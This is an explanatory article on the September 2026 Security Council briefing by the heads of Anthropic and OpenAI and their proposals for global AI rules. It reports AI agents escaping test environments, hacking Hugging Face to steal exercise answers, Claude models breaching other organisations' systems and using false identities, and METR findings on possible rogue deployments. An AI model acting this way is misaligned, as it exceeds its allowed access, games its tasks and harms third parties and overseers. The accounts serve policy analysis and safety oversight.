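# The Anthropic and OpenAI Appeal to the United Nations for Global AI Rules (September 2026)

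## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the competing American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity and asked governments to agree on common safeguards. They were invited to speak at a ministerial briefing in New York, which France had called and its foreign minister chaired. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, also briefed the Council, and ministers and ambassadors gave their governments' views. Press reports mention no resolution or other agreed text from the session. The news agencies' reports from the day all carry the September date, though some accounts place the meeting in October.

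### The companies and the dangers they described

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this sort of AI to the general public at the end of 2022. Amodei used to lead research at OpenAI, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Many of these models now work as agents that can be given a goal and carry out a long series of steps on their own, including writing and running code or using other people's computer systems.

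Amodei named two major risks, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of all four briefings. One is misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to do harm; Amodei's example was developing biological weapons. The other is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever anyone intended. These risks need different defences because a company can try to keep dangerous abilities from malicious customers by refusing requests and checking who is asking, but those measures don't help if the system itself has gone wrong.

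Bengio had given the Council a fuller account of the second danger a year earlier. His remarks are recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript with no official standing. He said researchers do not know how to reliably align the most advanced systems, including existing ones, so that they follow instructions and respect human norms and laws. He believed that if capabilities kept growing without that assurance, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked members to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". By September 2026 his tone had hardened, and he told the Council, "The dangers are real and imminent," as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

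### What the Council is, and what a briefing is

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which can debate almost anything but can only make recommendations on matters such as AI. The Security Council has 15 members and, on paper, much more power. The UN Charter gives it the main responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind all member states, including decisions on sanctions and the use of force.

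Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against (a veto) from a permanent member. The United States and China, which Reuters calls the two dominant players in AI development, can therefore each block any binding Council decision on AI, even if the other 14 members support it.

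A briefing does not require the Council to make a decision. The Council's rules of procedure let it invite people it considers competent to supply it with information, such as professors or company directors. Briefers cannot vote or propose a draft resolution. After they speak, the members make their own statements, and the meeting can end there. Sometimes the Council follows up with a resolution, or with a statement by its president that all the members have agreed. The Associated Press wrote that the executives "testified", which suggests a hearing in the US Congress, but they were there to inform governments.

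### Why France called it

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the country holding it can raise a subject of its choice. France held the presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* for Xinhua's Chinese service.

The meeting fell during the General Assembly's high-level week, when presidents and prime ministers come to New York to give their yearly speeches. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. Days before the session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential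 threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

A month later, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, Barrot wrote that he had called the meeting because of a run of serious accidents that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got round the protections that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. In a second series of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also should have had no internet access, entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to release malicious code using false identities. Barrot added that it would be naive to suppose governments had heard of every such incident.

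The minister was justifying his own initiative, but others back his account of the Hugging Face break-in. The Center on International Cooperation reports that a UN scientific panel described the incident just as the Assembly opened. By the panel's account, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before hacking the platform. Delangue, whose company was the victim, spoke about the attack in the Council. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

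France also had to explain why the Security Council should take up accidents of this kind, which are not obviously a matter of war and peace. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That argument concerns misuse, but the accidents that prompted the meeting were failures of control, and their link to the Council's mandate needs more argument.

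The meeting was planned for a week when foreign ministers would be in town for the General Assembly. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source said that the Council would probably meet on AI the following week, according to *IA* (2026), a dispatch on the French financial news site Boursorama. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*, by the trade journalist Swartz (2026), called it an "emergency" session, which made it sound more sudden than it was, though France plainly thought the matter urgent.

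### The four briefers

The day before the meeting, a French official said that Bengio would speak first, followed by Altman, then Amodei and Delangue, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Delangue appeared by video. The Associated Press called Delangue's connection "glitchy".

Bengio, often called a godfather of AI, spoke for the scientists and pressed for a shared way of defining and reporting AI incidents. Altman and Amodei asked for common international standards, and Amodei also wanted a few narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Delangue dissented from the other three, at least in tone, warning against fear-based stories about AI and arguing for openness. Awkwardly, Altman was in the room while the head of the company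 that OpenAI's models had broken into addressed the same meeting by video.

Reports disagree about Bengio's title on the UN's scientific panel on AI, but co-chair is better supported than vice-chair. The Brussels Times called him vice-chair in its preview of the session. Reuters and Xinhua, both writing after the session, call him co-chair, as do Shang and Tan in Chinese, where the two titles look nothing alike. The panel is separate from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, which Bengio was chairing when he briefed the Council in 2025.

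### Earlier sessions, and two new UN bodies

The Council had occasionally discussed AI before. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023, where China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The second took place in December 2024, during the American presidency of the Council. The United Nations announced it as a ministerial briefing that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would chair. Members also held informal discussions outside the Council's official programme. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, mentions one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation and another in April 2025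 on safe and inclusive AI.

South Korea put the subject back on the formal agenda on 24 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the French meeting, with its president, Lee Jae-myung, in the chair. This was an open debate, a format in which states outside the Council can ask to speak as well, and it ran for about three hours. Guterres set four priorities:

- keeping humans in charge of the use of force
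- building coherent rules across countries
- protecting the integrity of information in conflicts
- closing the gap between countries that have AI capacity and those that do not

Bengio spoke about misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued for smaller models that more of the world could afford to build. France's delegate at that meeting called AI "the major technological revolution of our century", according to the UN press release *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

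Loss of control had already come up in the Council as one of many topics in an earlier debate, but the French meeting made it the central topic. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. According to Le Grand Continent, it was also the first time the Council had called in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

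UN members still disagreed about whether the Council should be doing this at all. At the end of 2025, four Council members issued a statement on AI that urged states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks" but did not claim a governing role for the Council. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, interprets that careful wording as a sign of how divided states were over the question.

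The General Assembly had set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, gathers experts to assess the evidence on what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them, which few governments can do alone. Its description of the Hugging Face break-in is an early example. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss how to manage the technology. Guterres told the Council in 2025 that the two bodies would link science to policy and give "every country a seat at the table", according to the United Nations transcript. That is the main contrast with the Security Council, where most countries have no seat in any given year. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding decisions.

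### What came of the meeting

Xinhua's summary describes the four briefings and mentions no vote, resolution or presidential statement. That is expected given the format, so it is weak evidence of failure. It does mean that the meeting placed no new obligations on any state or on either company.

In his October essay, Barrot described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". On 24 November, two months after the meeting, Guterres was still urging states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

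### Where "for the sake of humanity" comes from

Much of the public heard about the meeting through one Associated Press story by Seth Borenstein and Jennifer Peltz. An early version, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026), appeared on Netscape's news page under a headline about the danger to humankind, with no plea in it. The version in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) carried the headline "For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created". This reads like a quotation, but as far as the reports show, neither executive said it. The story's opening says the executives "pleaded" with the UN to save the world by "somehow regulating" their technology, but those are the reporters' words.

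The reporters quote similar but more guarded, conditional remarks. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Reuters reported that Altman also told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments would have to cooperate. ABC News quotes only the chairman, Barrot, calling outright for regulation. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that "the international community must now regulate AI".

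## What Amodei and Altman asked for

Amodei made four requests of governments and Altman made five, and their requests overlapped on testing and accident reporting. Both were more specific than Barrot, whose word "regulate" could mean anything from a voluntary shared test to an inspector who can shut down a laboratory. Most of their requests were near the milder end of that range.

### Amodei's requests

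Amodei wanted countries to agree that nobody may use AI to develop biological weapons. More than 180 states have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975. A new agreement would add little if it covered only governments' own actions, and more if it also required them to make sure that models built on their territory refuse to help. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) says nations should agree on "not letting AI build biological weapons", which suggests the broader agreement.

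He also asked for ways to verify what models can do and whether companies and governments keep their commitments. Evaluators can check capabilities mostly by giving a model a series of tasks and measuring how far it gets. Commitments are harder to check because the other party may have reasons to hide a breach, and inspectors need access to computers, records or staff that a rival would rather not show.

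His request to "establish common standards" covered testing, loss of control and misuse. Common standards are agreed methods for measuring what a model can do, judging its risks and deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. A standard on misuse might set how much help a model may give a beginner with a dangerous pathogen before its developer must add protections. A standard on loss of control might specify how testers check whether a model evades monitoring or resists being switched off.

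Finally, Amodei asked for notification of serious incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face would surely qualify, but other cases are less clear because governments have not agreed on a definition. A working scheme would also need rules on who notifies whom and how soon.

### Altman's requests

Altman asked for shared methods of measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, which is essentially what Amodei asked for. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes Altman's request as a call for international AI standards.

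He wanted people to keep meaningful oversight of AI systems. Oversight is meaningful only if people have enough information and time to judge what a system is doing, and the authority to overrule it. A person who clicks "approve" on hundreds of an agent's actions an hour doesn't have time to judge them.

He asked for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and for secure channels through which governments and companies could share safety incidents. The channels are a separate request because a report of an AI break-in may describe a weakness that someone else could exploit. If a company's only way to share such a report is to publish it, it will often keep quiet.

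In his last request, Altman said that democratic processes and "governments accountable to the people that they serve" must shape the most important decisions, according to ABC News. This was an odd thing to ask of the Security Council, because two years earlier Altman had contrasted democratic AI with authoritarian AI, and by that contrast not every government there was accountable.

Both men also asked the world to ensure that no single company or country holds the power of AI, according to Borenstein and Peltz. This is more a goal than a specific policy, since governments could pursue it in many ways, from competition law to chip export controls.

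Neither Amodei nor Altman included a general slowdown in his list of requests, although both were known for having called for one. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had introduced them that way the day before the meeting. In the Council they presented slowing down mainly as something their companies would do. Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) describes a call for restraint in AI development, but none of the nine requests would oblige a government to limit its pace.

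### Standards, agreements, rules and regulators

Headlines tend to treat different kinds of proposal as the same. When Altman spoke at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the headline of Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) said he was calling for a "Global AI Regulator". The summary under it describes a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reports breaches to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

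A shared technical standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something. For example, shipping containers have standard dimensions, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container loaded in Shanghai. No treaty forces anyone to use those dimensions. Standards spread because they are useful, or because a customer, insurer or government insists on them.

An agreement between states may be a treaty, which is binding in international law, or a non-binding political declaration. Both are commitments by governments, and a company usually has no obligations under either until its own country turns the commitment into law.

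A binding rule creates a legal duty, normally with a penalty for breaking it. Most are national, but the Security Council can bind every UN member. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw the development of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups.

An enforcement body can find out whether someone has broken a rule and act on it. Amodei's preferred model for American AI law is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft.

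Sorted this way, the requests fall mostly under standards and agreements.

| Request | Who made it | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Agreement between states |
| Ways to verify capabilities | Amodei | Technical standard |
| Ways to verify commitments | Amodei | Agreement between states, with someone appointed to check |
| Common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse | Amodei | Technical standard |
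| Notification of serious incidents | Amodei | Agreement between states |
| Common methods to measure capabilities and risks | Altman | Technical standard |
| Meaningful human oversight | Altman | Principle that a government could turn into a binding rule |
| Fast and accurate incident reports | Altman | Technical standard if voluntary, binding rule if compulsory |
| Secure channels between governments and companies | Altman | Working arrangement, which states could fix by agreement |
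| Decisions shaped by accountable governments | Altman | Principle about who decides |

Some of these placements are debatable. Incident reporting is the hardest to place because it could include both a common report form, which is a standard, and a deadline enforced by fines, which is a rule. Verification has two rows in the table, although Amodei made it a single request, because it comes closer than anything else on his list to needing a new institution. Someone has to check that commitments are kept, and the party being inspected has to give them access.

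Neither Amodei nor Altman asked for a UN regulator in the remarks that the press reported. The closest they came is in a paraphrase by Borenstein and Peltz, who write that both executives said the countries of the world, through the Security Council, have to set "safeguards of some kind", which the reporters explain as "actual controls". If the paraphrase is exact, both men wanted the Council to act, which it could do by making a binding rule, as it did in 2004. But "of some kind" leaves the form of the safeguards open, and the paraphrase includes no agency, licence or penalty.

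Bengio went further than either executive. He called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing requires a binding rule that nobody may build or release certain systems without permission, and an authority that can refuse permission.

### Altman's proposals from 2023 to early 2026

Altman had himself asked for licensing in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Later that month he and OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI far more capable than people. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for such systems. Projects above a set threshold of capability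 or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, backed by the new organisation.

That was a proposal for an international regulator, and it included an early version of pacing. In September 2026, Altman asked the Security Council for much less, although by then he was describing the danger as already present. The political setting may explain part of the difference. The day before the meeting, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. If Altman had asked for an international regulator, he would have been requesting something his own government had just refused.

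His position did not simply shrink over those three years, however. Ma (2024) reported in Fortune that in July 2024 he was arguing for a US-led coalition to make sure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. In New Delhi in February 2026, he returned to the idea of a worldwide body modeled on the IAEA. He seems to have kept both ideas and raised whichever suited the occasion.

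### Amodei's essay of June 2026

Amodei's early proposals were for American law. In July 2023 he recommended to the Senate that the United States secure its supply of advanced chips and build a system for testing and auditing powerful models. For some time after that, Anthropic campaigned mainly for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic took this approach because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

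By June 2026 he thought that period was over. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He now wanted binding regulation on the pattern of the FAA. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

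- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would have to promptly report safety incidents in the same areas. Either a government agency or private evaluators licensed and inspected by the government could do the testing. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need tougher measures.

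For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would align their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. They would also defend one another against hostile AI and refuse to use it for repression at home. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no power to regulate its members. It would grow by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage, and Amodei wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

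He had asked Washington for binding rules and a regulator three months before he asked the Security Council for standards and agreements. The two sets of requests are consistent if each country is supposed to enforce the common standards itself. On that reading, the UN would help governments measure the same things and keep a few shared promises, while national authorities would still have the power to stop a release.

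### A US-led forum and the AI workers' statement

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also set out their views in a June 2026 note about the company's future. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes it as a list of goals for what Altman called OpenAI's "third phase". They recommitted the company to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, on condition that it benefits all of humanity. As TechRadar summarises it, the note was about what OpenAI intended to build and for whom, so it is weak evidence of what Altman wanted from governments.

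The international proposal came soon afterwards, on 17 June, when AI executives backed a coalition led by the United States at a lunch during the G7 summit in France. China is not a member of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy), and it was neither at the lunch nor included in the plan.

Two weeks later, Altman described the idea in more detail in the Financial Times. He proposed "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards" and provides impartial expert analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow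 the rules".

That last clause would give the forum its force. If losing access to the best models hurt enough, the forum would not need inspectors with legal powers. Amodei's coalition would use the same kind of incentive further up the supply chain, by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI. That is hard to reconcile with putting one country in charge of the forum, unless he meant that the United States would convene the members without controlling them.

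On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi, which reprinted the statement and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

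The signatories began by writing that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", they wrote. Because every company and country faces competitive pressure, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

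They asked for a way to slow AI down but did not specify when it should be used. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes the same distinction when she describes tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement was also addressed only to the US government, though it described an international effort not limited to democracies or allies.

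Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters at the US Capitol on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI as models grow more capable. The statement was therefore partly a company position as well as a protest by people below the leadership. This makes it somewhat less independent, but better evidence of what the companies were willing to support in public.

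### The September calls to "pace the frontier"

On 12 September, eleven days before the Council met, Amodei used the workers' phrase to demand a slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in an essay on his website. In July he had signed a request only for the means to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

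He said pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting the training of models. He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause, which date back to 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he said, was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, he argued, they could use the time to reduce the risk greatly.

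His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
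- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. His reply did not commit him to Amodei's views on dealing with authoritarian states. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the competing Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) treated the two replies as support from rivals. The three men rarely agreed on anything in public. Four days later, the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted that carrying out the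 agreement would be harder.

Much of what Amodei asked of the Council is already in this essay. In it, he proposed the evaluators as an answer to the problem of verification and listed common standards among the tasks for democracies. His largest omission in New York was the essay's limit on the rate of progress. He had assigned that limit to democratic countries, so leaving it off a list addressed to the whole Council was at least consistent.

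### From a club without China to a Council with it

In June and July, Amodei and Altman had proposed groups led by democracies or by the United States. In September they addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat and a veto. Their appearance there is poor evidence that they had given up on their earlier proposals in favour of a body that includes China, because France chose the venue and issued the invitations, and few executives would turn down the Security Council because they preferred another forum.

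Amodei's essay of 12 September is better evidence, because he chose its contents. In his June plan, China could take part only by joining the coalition, which meant accepting the members' standards and giving up AI-powered repression. Until it joined, the members would deny it advanced chips. In the September plan, democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, without requiring them to become more democratic first.

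Amodei's list for the Council was meant for a wider group of countries than the June coalition, but it covered fewer subjects. The June coalition covered trade, defence, economic policy and civil liberties as well as safety. The list for the Council covered biological weapons, testing, verification and incidents, where governments that distrust each other might still share an interest. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to the June essay, had argued for more, including a dedicated General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI.

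Anthropic did not change its position on chips. On the day the September essay appeared, its public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China", Berkowitz reported. Anthropic explained its reasoning in a paper on how competition between the United States and China might stand in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that they should not squander their advantage in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier models.

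Anthropic was thus asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind in AI. Rivals have managed this before, as when the United States and its allies kept restricting technology exports to the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. But those two powers were roughly equal in the weapons they were limiting. A country that believes it is behind may see slower progress at the frontier as a chance to catch up, or it may suspect that the leader wants to make the gap permanent.

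The day after the essay appeared, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, raised a related objection in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. He sees a contradiction in arguing that AI may become powerful enough to decide everything between nations, and may also escape human control, while assuming that the United States would still control its own. Amodei's best reply is probably that a lead gives democracies time to slow down without being overtaken. That works only if they use the time for safety, and it does not address a loss of control inside the leading country.

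Altman's position on China is less clear. The forum he proposed in July would be open to countries that follow its rules, but the United States would lead it. His requests to the Council would work with or without such a forum, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind since July.

Amodei removed most of the doubt about his own view in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step of his plan but named China, where he had written "authoritarian governments" in September. He wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauded the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is similar to one of his September requests to the Council.

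## The argument that no company or country can manage the risk alone

A hotline with Beijing or a safety test that every laboratory uses is worth the diplomatic trouble only if nobody can deal with the danger at home. Amodei told the Council that, whatever Anthropic did, managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", ABC News reported. Bengio extended the point to countries when he described a threat "that none can contain alone", in remarks that Reuters quoted. Neither man set out the reasoning step by step, but the speeches add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

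1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, loss of control or concentrated power.
2. One company's caution does not remove the danger, because other companies carry on.
3. One country's rules do not remove it either, because harm and models both cross borders.
4. Governments therefore need common safeguards.

### Two lessons from the attack on Hugging Face

In the July attack, the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's internal test carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). Amodei took the attack as a warning about what a more capable swarm could do to the whole internet, but Delangue concluded that open-source AI helps defenders.

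"The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he told the Council. By asymmetry he meant that attackers may be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries may have powerful AI while everyone else does not. As evidence, he said that when his team tried to fight back, it first turned to closed frontier models, which customers can use only through the developer and with the developer's safeguards in place. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the team's requests.

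Hugging Face then used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Forlini (2026) reported the switch in Fortune on 20 July, two months before Delangue described it to the Council. By then he was also using such models to repel other attacks and to fix weaknesses in the company's own code.

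Delangue also warned that people were describing the attack in human-like terms and with science-fiction imagery, and that the fear this causes leads to poor decisions. Some journalists had similar doubts. In *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA*, Manach (2026) reported criticism that accounts of AI agents no longer matched reality, and noted that OpenAI had given the analysis of the attack to people without the relevant expertise.

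Delangue has strong evidence for one narrow point, which is that a safeguard that refuses everyone who asks about an intrusion will also refuse the victim. But a developer could fix that by giving verified defenders special access, without publishing the model. Attackers can use the same open model that helped Hugging Face, and Z.ai cannot recall the copies. One successful defence against agents that were looking for test answers is also weak evidence that defenders could stop a stronger swarm with a worse goal. Delangue had a commercial stake as well, because his company's business is hosting open models, and Nvidia has since bought it, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), an admiring article on a French open-source news site.

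He made a better objection in a CBS interview in August, which Webull summarised. He said that stopping companies from releasing models would not have prevented the accidents, because they involved unreleased models. Any safeguard that begins at release has the same problem, so a rule meant to prevent more accidents like those in July would have to cover what companies do with a model while they are still testing it.

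Delangue supported some rules. On 25 July he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In the Council he asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and for mandatory disclosure of incidents, including the full record of what the agents did. He and Amodei disagreed about how frightened to be and who should have powerful models, but both wanted accidents reported.

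### How dangerous the models are now

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. It later walked back that position, according to a critic's list reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

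The results of a British test are harder to blame on a bad connection, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the rate of about one in five doesn't apply to the versions ordinary customers use.

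These failures of control hurt people, but none came close to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far apart the two are by studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Keeping one going while the company tried to shut it down would be much harder than starting it.

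In August Anthropic published a report on its models up to 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave. They also found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

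The review was fairly light. The three relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR is also closer to the AI industry than an accountant is to the firm being audited. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

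Even so, the review suggests that the first premise is weak as a description of the models of July 2026 but much stronger as a claim about their successors, because a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability becomes less safe as it improves. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

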